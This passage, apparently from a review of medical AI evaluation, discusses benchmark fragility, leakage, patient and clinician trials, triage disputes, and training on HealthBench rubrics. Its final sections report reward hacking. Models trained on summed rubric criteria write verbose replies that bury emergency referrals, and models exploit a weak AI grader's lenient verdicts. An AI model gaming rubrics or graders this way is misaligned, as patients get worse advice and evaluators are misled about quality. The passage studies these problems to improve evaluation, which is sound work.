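A defender of these benchmarks can reply that the altered questions are unnatural. Exam writers ask for the "most likely" cause or the "best" next step, so a candidate only has to compare the options. To choose "None of the other answers," the candidate must be confident enough to rule out all the others. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics*, which used the same kind of substitution, counts this as a strength because it takes deductive reasoning, but it also makes the question harder. In Bedi and colleagues' own sample, 32 of the 100 altered questions did not make the final set, presumably because another option had become defensible.

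Doctors would probably lose some points too, but Bedi and colleagues didn't test any doctors or students, so their experiment can't show how many points. DeepSeek-R1's loss of 9 points might be no worse than a good doctor's.

The models can be compared with each other without a human baseline. DeepSeek-R1 and one of the middle three models both got 63 of the 68 original questions right. On the altered versions, DeepSeek-R1 got 57 right and the other model got 40. The altered questions may be unnatural, but they were equally unnatural for both models, and a gap of 17 questions is too large to put down to luck. The two models therefore differ in a way that their original scores did not show.

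Some alterations reflect what doctors see in practice. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) swapped brand and generic names for the same drugs in MedQA and MedMCQA. Doctors regularly see both kinds of name. The scores of models available at the time fell by between 1% and 10%, a much smaller effect than Bedi and colleagues found.

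The German exams come with results from actual students, which allows a fairer comparison. On the second-year exam, students also did worse on questions with images, averaging 64.3% against 71.2% on those without, a drop of 6.9 points. The drop was 2.3 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 7.4 for GPT-5.4 and 16.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, though Claude still scored 82.5% on the image questions, well above the students. Cirkel and colleagues left the images in place, so their results cannot show how much the models relied on them.

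### How strong is the evidence of leakage?

MedQA's questions were on the web before it was a benchmark, so language models have very likely seen many of them. Gallifant and colleagues searched Dolma, an open collection of training text, for runs of eight words that matched MedQA's test questions. Cirkel and colleagues report that 99.21% of the questions were detectable. That figure probably overstates how much of the test is in Dolma, because exam questions share stock phrases, and an eight-word match does not prove that the whole question is there, let alone its answer. Dolma is also only a stand-in for the secret training data of commercial models.

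Google used a much stricter rule when it checked Med-PaLM 2, counting a question as overlapping only if the whole question, or at least 512 consecutive characters of it, appeared in the training text. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) recommends this kind of search over questioning a finished model, which cannot establish whether the test questions were in its training text. Outsiders can usually only question the model.

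Tests of whether models have memorised medical benchmark questions have mostly been negative. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) gave models the first half of each question in several medical sets and asked for the rest. The OpenAI models' completions were typically only 20–25% similar to the real text. A close match would have been good evidence of memorisation, but the lack of one does not prove that the questions were absent from the training data.

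Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the four options and asked them to reconstruct the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus produced a question on the same point for 30% of the MedQA items, but the researchers' own checks suggest inference rather than memory. Of 120 successful reconstructions, two AI raters judged that 107 could have been inferred from the options and textbook knowledge, and found none that contained a distinctive detail of the original. In another check, twelve models completed 180 half-questions, with and without being told which benchmark each came from. Near-verbatim completions were rare, with 10 out of 2,160 when the benchmark was named and 4 out of 2,160 when it was not.

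The models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of those they could not. But easy questions are probably easier both to answer and to reconstruct. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, the link between reconstructing a question and answering it correctly almost disappeared.

Testing models on newer questions is another check, though a weak one. Every model scored lower on MedBullets, whose questions went online from 2022, than on MedQA. Scores fell by an average of 7.7 points for the six larger models and 12.3 for the six smaller ones. Nobody matched the two sets for difficulty, whereas GSM1k was matched to an existing test of school arithmetic, and MedBullets is also public. The drop looks more like the effect of harder questions on MedBullets than of leaked questions on MedQA, since the weaker models lost more,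 as they had on the new ImageNet images.

There is therefore little evidence that leakage raised MedQA scores, although the questions could easily have leaked. Leading models also scored close to 100% on the official German questions, which came from a restricted archive. This suggests that they don't need leaked questions to score well, though the archive was not completely secret, because earlier researchers had found German exam questions on study platforms. Models could still have gained from practising on similar material, since MedQA and MedMCQA come with almost 200,000 questions for training and development.

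### Exam scores and clinical evaluations

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, examined how well exam scores predict clinical work. They collected 702 evaluations of 85 models from 168 studies of clinical tasks and compared the models' rankings there with their rankings on benchmarks. MedQA's rankings matched the clinical ones most closely, with a Spearman's correlation of 0.59 and a Kendall's tau of 0.52. Both measure agreement between rankings on a scale from -1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.52 means that MedQA and a clinical evaluation agree on which of two models is better about 76% of the time.

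That is useful but far from reliable. Medical benchmarks correlated much more strongly with one another, with an average Spearman coefficient of 0.79. MedQA scores predicted performance on diagnosis, treatment and medical knowledge better than performance on communicating with patients, managing their overall care or extracting information from records.

GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, had a correlation of 0.54 with the clinical evaluations, and HumanEval, a programming test, had 0.52. A benchmark with no medicine in it predicted clinical results almost as well as the licensing questions did. Much of MedQA's predictive power probably comes from stronger models tending to do better at everything. If so, MedQA will be less useful for choosing between leading models, which are close in both general ability and MedQA scores.

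The 0.59 is also hard to interpret because many of the "clinical" evaluations were exams themselves. Two thirds used multiple-choice questions, and 39% drew on quizzes or board exams, which probably makes MedQA look more predictive of real practice than it is. On the other hand, a typical task compared fewer than four models, so chance could easily distort a ranking and make the relationship look weaker than it is. Kim and Yoon also had to estimate 42% of the medical benchmark scores statistically because nobody had published them.

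Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*. They report that leading models score 84–90% on tests of knowledge but only 45–69% on tests of practice, and conclude that exam scores are misleading proxies for clinical readiness. However, the two ranges come from different tests with different scoring rules. HealthBench, for example, grades free-text answers against rubrics, so a score of 60% on it is not equivalent to answering 60% of exam questions correctly. Some of the practice tests may also be harder, for doctors as well as models.

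Gong and colleagues cite research in which a model's diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written cases to 62.7% when it had to talk with a patient. They also cite a review which found that only 5% of 761 evaluations of language models in medicine used data from real patients.

Rao and colleagues tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. They revealed each case in stages, as a doctor would encounter it. The models did best at naming the final diagnosis, by which point they had most of the information. They did worst at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor should consider at the start, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions. The scoring was strict, since a model failed a question if it left out one correct condition or included one wrong one, and the researchers left the models' optional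 reasoning modes off. Even so, a licensing question with four options hardly tests this skill, because the exam writer has already listed the possible answers.

An exam that is a reasonable test for people can be a poor one for AI. Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Benchmarks* that medical students in the United Kingdom take a practical assessment of their clinical skills as well as a written test. Questions that are hard for people are also often easy for models, and vice versa. On the German exams, the correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for models was only about 0.3. On the 197 fifth-year questions that at most 30% of students answered correctly, the four best models scored between 93% and 98%. On each of another 323 questions, at least two of the leading models were wrong, though students got 63% of these questions right on average. A student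 who scores 98% has almost certainly mastered the easier material, but a model with the same score may not have.

The percentage also doesn't show how serious the mistakes are. Sun and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 passed Japan's medical licensing exam, but language models sometimes chose options that doctors must strictly avoid. A plain accuracy score counts each of those choices the same as a harmless mistake.

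## Trials of medical chatbots with patients and clinicians

People who ask a chatbot about their health must decide which symptoms to mention and what to do about the reply, but a licensing exam tests neither decision. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial from the University of Oxford that measured how much difference these decisions make.

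### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill in daily life. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine visit to a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

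Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom played the patients. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants each worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and listing the conditions they had in mind. The trial continued until every group had produced 600 responses.

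The researchers also gave the full scenarios straight to the models, to see how well they did without a human user.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 46% of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name the most serious possibilities. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action, and about 43% of all responses were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

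People using the models scored about 60 points lower than the models alone at naming conditions. At choosing a course of action, which matters more to a patient, they scored only about 13 points lower, largely because the models alone had not done well.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations with users, well below their scores on the full scenarios. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 users had left important details out of their first message, and only seven of them mentioned more symptoms later. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

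Users also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Neither of the usual tests would have predicted this result. The Oxford team picked 236 MedQA exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios and compared each model's score on them with its users' results. In several cases the model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored under 20%, and overall the models' scores were largely unrelated to their users' scores. Kim and Yoon's finding that MedQA partly predicts clinical rankings can still be true, because they compared dozens of models with one another. The Oxford team compared ten topics within each of three models,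 and three models are too few to show whether an exam would identify the best chatbot for the public.

For the other test, a second language model played the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. Where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on the course of action, real people scored only two or three points higher, with wide margins of error. The two groups' scores on naming conditions were unrelated.

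The participants were acting, and someone with a real headache may describe it better or panic. The models are also old. OpenAI replied that it has since corrected some of the problems, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether their users would benefit.

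Tuning to tests cannot explain why accuracy fell in this trial when people used the models. Doctors wrote new scenarios that the models had not trained on, and the trial tested the same models on the same scenarios with and without users. The models' 95% score without users reflects a real ability to name conditions from a complete description, but most users did not give them one or make good use of the answer.

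### The task gap and the outcome gap

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, offer a way to divide up such a fall. Every benchmark assumes certain things about how people will use the model. If *R*_B is the score on the benchmark and *R*_D the score in actual use, then

*R*_D − *R*_B ≈ the sum of Γ_a over all assumptions *a*

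where Γ_a is the change in score when assumption *a* no longer holds. They sort the assumptions into two kinds. Task assumptions concern the conversation, for instance that the user describes everything in one message, and researchers can check them by collecting real conversations. Outcome assumptions concern what happens afterwards, such as whether the user takes the advice and whether it improves the patient's health. Conversations alone cannot settle these. The task gap is the part of the fall that comes from task assumptions, and the outcome gap is the part that comes from outcome assumptions.

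Raman and colleagues apply this to the Oxford results for naming conditions, dropping one assumption at a time.

| Conditions of the test | Score | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' full description, one message | 95% | |
| Patient's own description, one message | 83% | 12 |
| Patient's own description, full conversation | 64% | 19 |
| User gives the final answer | 34% | 30 |

The task gap is 12 + 19, or 31 points, and the outcome gap is 30.

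The even split is uncertain because it depends on how often the model mentioned a relevant condition. Bean and colleagues' own count averages 69% of conversations, compared with 64% here. With their figure, the task gap would be 26 points and the outcome gap 35.

The split also depends on the order of the steps, as Raman and colleagues partly acknowledge. They note that the two task steps add up to the same total in either order, but that holds only if both come before the outcome step. In their calculation, users reduced the success rate from 64% to 34%, keeping about 53% of the successes. If users also kept 53% when the model had seen the full description, the outcome step would lower the score from 95% to about 50%, a loss of 45 points, and leave only 16 points for the task gap. Nobody has run that experiment, so the safest conclusion is that both gaps are large.

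A benchmark made of real patients' conversations could close much of the task gap, although the Oxford simulations suggest that AI-generated patients are a poor substitute. The outcome gap depends on what people do with the advice, so no benchmark can close it. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend publishing each benchmark's assumptions on a standard form, then testing them in stages that end with behavioural studies or trials. They have not yet shown that this approach improves decisions about which models to use.

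Tuning models to exams could contribute to the task gap, because training a model mainly on self-contained questions does little to teach it to ask for missing details. The Oxford trial cannot confirm this because it did not compare models trained in different ways.

### An AI tool in Kenyan clinics

Clinicians know which findings matter, so a tool that advises them should lose less performance at the task stage. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied such a tool at 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. Most of the staff are clinical officers, who are licensed to diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. They could click a button in the patient's electronic record to send the notes, without identifying details, to GPT-4o for advice.

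A panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and judged that the model's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of them. Made-up or inaccurate information appeared in 3.4% of the replies, often because the model had misread an abbreviation, such as taking "FGC" to mean female genital circumcision instead of "fair general condition".

The clinicians changed nothing in response to the tool's advice in 917 visits (62%). Often nothing needed changing, but in 362 visits they kept to a potentially harmful plan after the tool gave helpful advice.

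The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and clinicians followed it at least partly in 67 of them (58%). Clinicians followed beneficial advice in 118 visits, or 22% of the times the tool offered it, according to Agweyu and colleagues. A given piece of potentially harmful advice was therefore more likely to end up in the notes than a piece of beneficial advice.

Ordinary reluctance to revise one's notes, rather than a preference for bad advice, could explain much of the difference between 58% and 22%. When the researchers re-examined the cases with major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who never read that advice would still appear to have followed it, whereas following beneficial advice usually required a change. Many of the major cases were also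 matters of judgement, and a single reviewer had contributed 10 of the 37. Follow-up found that no patient had been harmed by the advice.

The study had no control group, so the team ran a randomised trial in the same clinics from April to July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues describe the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). By the time of the trial, the tool gave its advice automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes this design as a safety net that runs in the background and marks possible errors in yellow or red. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days.

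Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is therefore consistent with a modest benefit or none.

Expert reviewers nevertheless rated the clinicians' work more highly when the clinicians had the tool. The odds that the recorded diagnosis or treatment plan was appropriate were about 1.7 times as high. In Raman and colleagues' terms, using a good treatment plan as a proxy for the patient's recovery relies on an outcome assumption. Most patients in these clinics recover regardless of the care they receive, so even real improvements in care may prevent few failures. Agweyu and colleagues say it would take more than 100,000 patients to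 detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

Neither Kenyan study used a public test that a developer could have tuned GPT-4o to. The model gave mostly sound advice on real patients, but it is uncertain what clinicians did with that advice and how much patients benefited.

### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

A bad score can be as misleading as a good one. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the public, in January 2026. In February, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. Healthcare Brew (2026) called the results "not great".

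The researchers, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 60 cases and tested each in 16 versions. The versions differed in the patient's race and sex, in obstacles to care such as a lack of insurance, and in whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose one letter from A to D, where A meant monitoring at home, C meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D meant going to the emergency department now.

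Only four of the 60 cases had D as their single correct answer. Two described a worsening asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each condition appeared once with test results and once without. Each case had 16 versions, giving 64 answers in total, and 33 of those rated the urgency too low. Of the 33, 28 were for asthma and 5 were for ketoacidosis, or 16% of the 32 ketoacidosis answers.

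Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and it recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers. Counting these with the others would lower the rate of missed emergencies from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the chatbot misses real users' emergencies, because that depends on which emergencies they have.

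In a post that Kucharski quotes in *Benchmark bickering*, a member of OpenAI's health team criticized the test's format because it forced a single answer after one message and did not let the model ask questions. When OpenAI reran the cases without these restrictions, the model asked for more context in over 80% of the apparently worrying ones. This shows that the format kept the chatbot from doing something it would normally do. But the quoted post does not give how often the model, after asking, went on to tell the patient to go to hospital.

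Ramaswamy and colleagues defended their design as lenient because real users leave out symptoms that the written cases included. The Oxford transcripts support their claim about real users. However, the design also barred the chatbot from asking questions, and a complete description doesn't make up for that when the right advice depends on something the patient could check.

### The Macquarie reanalysis

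Researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney tested how much the evaluation format affected the models' triage performance. In the first version of their paper, they argued that natural conversation restored that performance. After a larger experiment with the original 60 cases, they withdrew this as a general claim in the current version, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026).

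Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, received one version of each case in four formats. A doctor checked that the rewrites in a patient's words kept the same facts and urgency. Two AI graders converted the free-text answers into letter choices.

| Format | Answers in the accepted range, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording and instructions, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
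| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free text produced more under-triage, the opposite of what we would expect if OpenAI's objection were right. But all of those low scores were Cs, and the answers were more urgent than a C would indicate. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The graders recorded a C because they had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore conditional advice.

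A doctor reviewed a sample of 23 answers and considered 20 safe. In practice, the safety of such advice depends on patients carrying out the check and acting on the result, and the Oxford participants often failed to use good advice. A plain instruction to go to hospital may be safer in this respect, but would also send more people there unnecessarily.

Requiring a model to answer with a letter can also hide what it would otherwise advise. In an asthma case that the Macquarie team had created for an earlier experiment, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of 25 runs when it had to give a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in none of the letter runs and all 25 of the free ones, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. In the score equation, the test-specific gain is negative for GPT-5.2 and Gemini here, because the test makes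 them look worse than they are.

But having to answer with a single letter does not fully explain ChatGPT Health's result. On the original asthma case without test results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 15 of the 16 versions, while GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in all 16 under the same instructions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT Health, so they could not test how it would answer in another format.

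Doctors also disagree about the asthma case. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider it an emergency that no experienced clinician would delay treating. In the version with test results, the patient's carbon dioxide level was slightly raised, which is an early sign that breathing is failing. The doctor who checked the Macquarie data did not think the emergency department was the only acceptable answer for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. Most of the 52% therefore depends on a case whose correct answer is disputed.

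The objection to forced letters does not apply to another of the original findings. ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 answers to a patient with suicidal thoughts, but in none of the 16 when the same patient's message also included normal test results. Newer models still miss urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage in 8% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers to high-risk respiratory questions, 16% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 22% of Grok 4.1's, based on 50 answers from each model.

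Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which the model can ask questions and receive replies researchers wrote in advance. This would narrow the task gap without relying on simulated patients. Researchers would still need a study with real users to find out whether people then go to hospital.

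## HealthBench: when a public grading rubric becomes the training goal

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It lets a model answer health questions in its own words, which avoids the forced letter answers that complicated the ChatGPT Health results. Each of its 5,000 conversations ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply. An AI grader then checks that reply against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that doctors wrote for that conversation. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in all, about ten per conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on the benchmark, which covers 26 specialties and 49 languages.

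A reply on HealthBench can earn points for things that licensing exams don't test, such as asking for missing details or telling a worried parent when to go to hospital. But OpenAI published the rubrics along with the conversations, so a developer can train a model directly on them.

### From criteria to a percentage

Each criterion is worth up to 10 points for something a good reply should do, or up to 10 penalty points for a fault. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces part of the rubric for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. A reply earns 9 points for direct instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 for not recommending professional help if warning signs such as numbness appear.

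The grader decides yes or no on each criterion. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 for this, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The score for the conversation is then

score = (points earned − penalty points) / (all positive points available)

If the three neck criteria were the whole rubric, a reply that covered posture but not phone calls or warning signs would score (9 − 5)/15, or 27%. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that a single conversation can score below zero. The benchmark result is the average over all conversations, with a negative average counted as zero.

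Because the formula adds up points across criteria, a reply can make up for missing one criterion by meeting others. Suppose a user describes the symptoms of a heart attack. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to get emergency care now and 5 points for each of six easier things, such as listing possible causes, for a total of 40. A reply that meets the six easier criteria but never mentions emergency care scores 30/40, or 75%. A reply that says only to call an ambulance scores 10/40, or 25%, although it would help the patient much more.

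Adding a penalty does not necessarily fix this. If the rubric also deducted 10 points for not mentioning emergency care, the first reply would still score 50%, twice as much as the second. Reversing the order would take a deduction of more than 20 points, and no single criterion can deduct that much.

OpenAI also reports results on two narrower versions. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 difficult conversations. HealthBench Consensus uses only 34 criteria that at least two doctors validated, which cover basic matters such as whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly. In an early chart from OpenAI, GPT-4o scored 32.0% on the full benchmark and 0.0% on Hard, while o3 scored 59.8% and 31.6%. All seven models in the chart scored between 82.6% and 92.8% on Consensus.

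### The rubric as a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer a model produces. An answer key can supply the score in mathematics, and a set of tests can supply it in programming. For open-ended medical advice, developers can use a rubric and an AI grader. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, the grader scores each one, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. If a model had produced the two heart attack replies, their average would be 50%, and training would push the model towards the higher-scoring reply, which never mentions emergency care.

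Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), mostly at Amazon, used HealthBench's own grading criteria to train models from the Qwen3 family in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*. They trained the models on 4,000 of the benchmark's conversations and tested them on the other 1,000. To stop models from making up for poor accuracy with easy points for completeness, they trained on one class of criteria at a time instead of on the total score. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 78.8% with this method and 76.2% when trained on the total score.

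These figures are not directly comparable with the much lower scores of the leading commercial models, which are below 60% in OpenAI's latest tests. Lan and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the grader, and a more lenient grader gives higher scores. Keeping 1,000 conversations out of training prevents a model from memorising their rubrics, but it could still learn what this kind of rubric tends to reward or what this grader tends to miss. The researchers disclosed their split and were comparing training methods, so the paper's readers are unlikely to mistake the result for a product's score.

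A developer can also train on the general principles in the rubrics. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) grouped similar HealthBench criteria and reduced them to 29 reusable ones, such as not inventing laboratory results. For each question, a model selects the relevant criteria, and a grader's verdicts on them become the reward. Yang and colleagues report that models trained this way did about as well as models trained on the doctors' original rubrics, in tests on unseen HealthBench conversations and on a Chinese benchmark with different criteria. The Chinese benchmark is the more informative test because the 29 criteria came from HealthBench. They also tried putting the selected criteria in the prompt, which requires no training.

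Baichuan, a Chinese company that builds medical models, has used a related method. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with a "dynamic verifier system" for clinical scenarios, which the company built itself to replace graders that check answers against fixed data. The company reported that the resulting 32-billion-parameter model beat every other open model on HealthBench, including OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120B. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) reports that that model's successor scored 65.1 on the full benchmark and 44.4 on Hard, compared with 63.3 and 42.0 for GPT-5.2.

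Another medical model, Shanzhi-M1, was trained with a reward model built around rubrics. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025) states that all its training data is distinct from HealthBench. That addresses the concern about contamination, but a model can become good at satisfying rubrics without seeing the ones in the test, much as the models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study became good at multiple choice. This counts as ability only if the resulting answers are better for patients.

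Much less is known about the largest laboratories. OpenAI's safety reports for two of its models, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), do not mention health rubrics in their general accounts of training. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says that doctors have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses and that their feedback becomes rubrics for measuring answers. It does not say whether those rubrics also serve as training rewards.

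OpenAI researchers have at least experimented with something similar. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios, some about health, to encourage traits such as truthfulness. Several of them had also worked on HealthBench. This shows that OpenAI has the method, but not that it used HealthBench or its rubrics to train a product.

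### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines how training on a rubric changes a model's answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical questions from RubricHub, a public collection of automatically generated rubrics. The reward was the usual weighted sum. They then gave the model's replies to HealthBench conversations two scores. Rubric coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on the criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the Consensus criteria, which were not used in training.

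Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who looked only at the usual HealthBench score would have seen a 5.5-point gain.

After training, the model wrote about four times as much. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which requires that a referral to medical care not be buried in verbose text. In another case, it didn't advise calling 911 until more than 2,000 characters into its reply.

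The researchers found the incentive for this before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming one more concrete item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Recommending a risky and unnecessary test barely changed the reward, because the rubric had no criterion against it.

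They then varied one part of the training at a time to find the cause.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, combined into groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
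| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Answer length did not explain the problem, since halving the limit made the answers 42% shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness. The training questions did not explain it either, since appropriateness rose to 66.3 when the model learned by imitating RubricHub's sample answers, without any reward.

GPT-5.6 Luna ranked the training methods in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the grader that produced the main scores. The researchers also showed both graders pairs of answers without any rubric. Leaving out ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek chose the untrained model's answer 66% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna chose it 94% of the time.

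### Grouping the criteria

The remedy proposed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is to stop paying for each criterion separately. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, for instance ruling out dangerous conditions, choosing tests, and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its points only if the reply meets every criterion in it:

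reward = (sum of the points of all fully met groups) / (sum of the points of all groups)

In the heart attack example, suppose one group contains the emergency criterion and two of the easy ones, and a second group contains the other four easy criteria. Each group is worth 20 points. The reply that never mentions emergency care now scores 50% instead of 75%. Adding the missing instruction would raise its score by 50 percentage points instead of 25, so training rewards the model more for including it.

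Grouping does not rank the two replies correctly, because the score of the one that says only to call an ambulance drops from 25% to zero. The researchers also rewrite each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, which names a fault that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. A model can offset an ordinary deduction by writing more, but it can't make up for a voided group that way.

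With both changes, appropriateness reached 36.8 and coverage 35.0. This recovered just under 40% of the lost appropriateness, but the replies were still about three times as long as the untrained model's. Points gained in one group can still make up for points lost in another, so adding material still raises the score. Giving one overall mark for the whole checklist worked about equally well in medicine, so the evidence against summing separate criteria is stronger than the evidence for this particular grouping.

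Tripling the weight of critical criteria did not help. In the heart attack example, tripling the 10-point criterion would only tie the two replies, at 30 of the 60 available points each. The easy criteria would also still be easier to learn.

The experiment used small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and each gave a single reply. Larger models may respond differently to the same reward. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1's replies on the Consensus set averaged 4,171 characters and still scored 95.8%, so a capable model can write long replies and still meet the basic criteria, at least by OpenAI's grading.

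The appropriateness scores also came from an AI grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its agreement with individual doctors' verdicts was 0.62, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the average doctor and 0.71 for GPT-4.1. Its agreement was lowest on criteria about how complex a reply should be, at 0.45 against the doctors' 0.57. A bias on those criteria would matter for such long replies, but GPT-5.6 Luna's verdicts make it unlikely that grader bias explains the whole fall in appropriateness.

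### Grader errors and gaps in the rubric

A model can gain undeserved points because the grader makes mistakes or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI separate these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on RubricHub questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. On medical answers from before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%.

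Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit and calculated what share, weighted by points, all three panel models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine, so by the end most of the newly earned credit was undeserved. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The same difference appeared on HealthBench, which was not used in training. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its improvement, even though its training reward was still rising. The model trained with the strong grader reached 31.6% and was still improving when training ended.

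Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes, in similar proportions. They gave credit when a reply met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required statement, or mentioned something related but different. A grader that is right 92% of the time on ordinary answers can therefore still have weaknesses that a model could learn to exploit during training.

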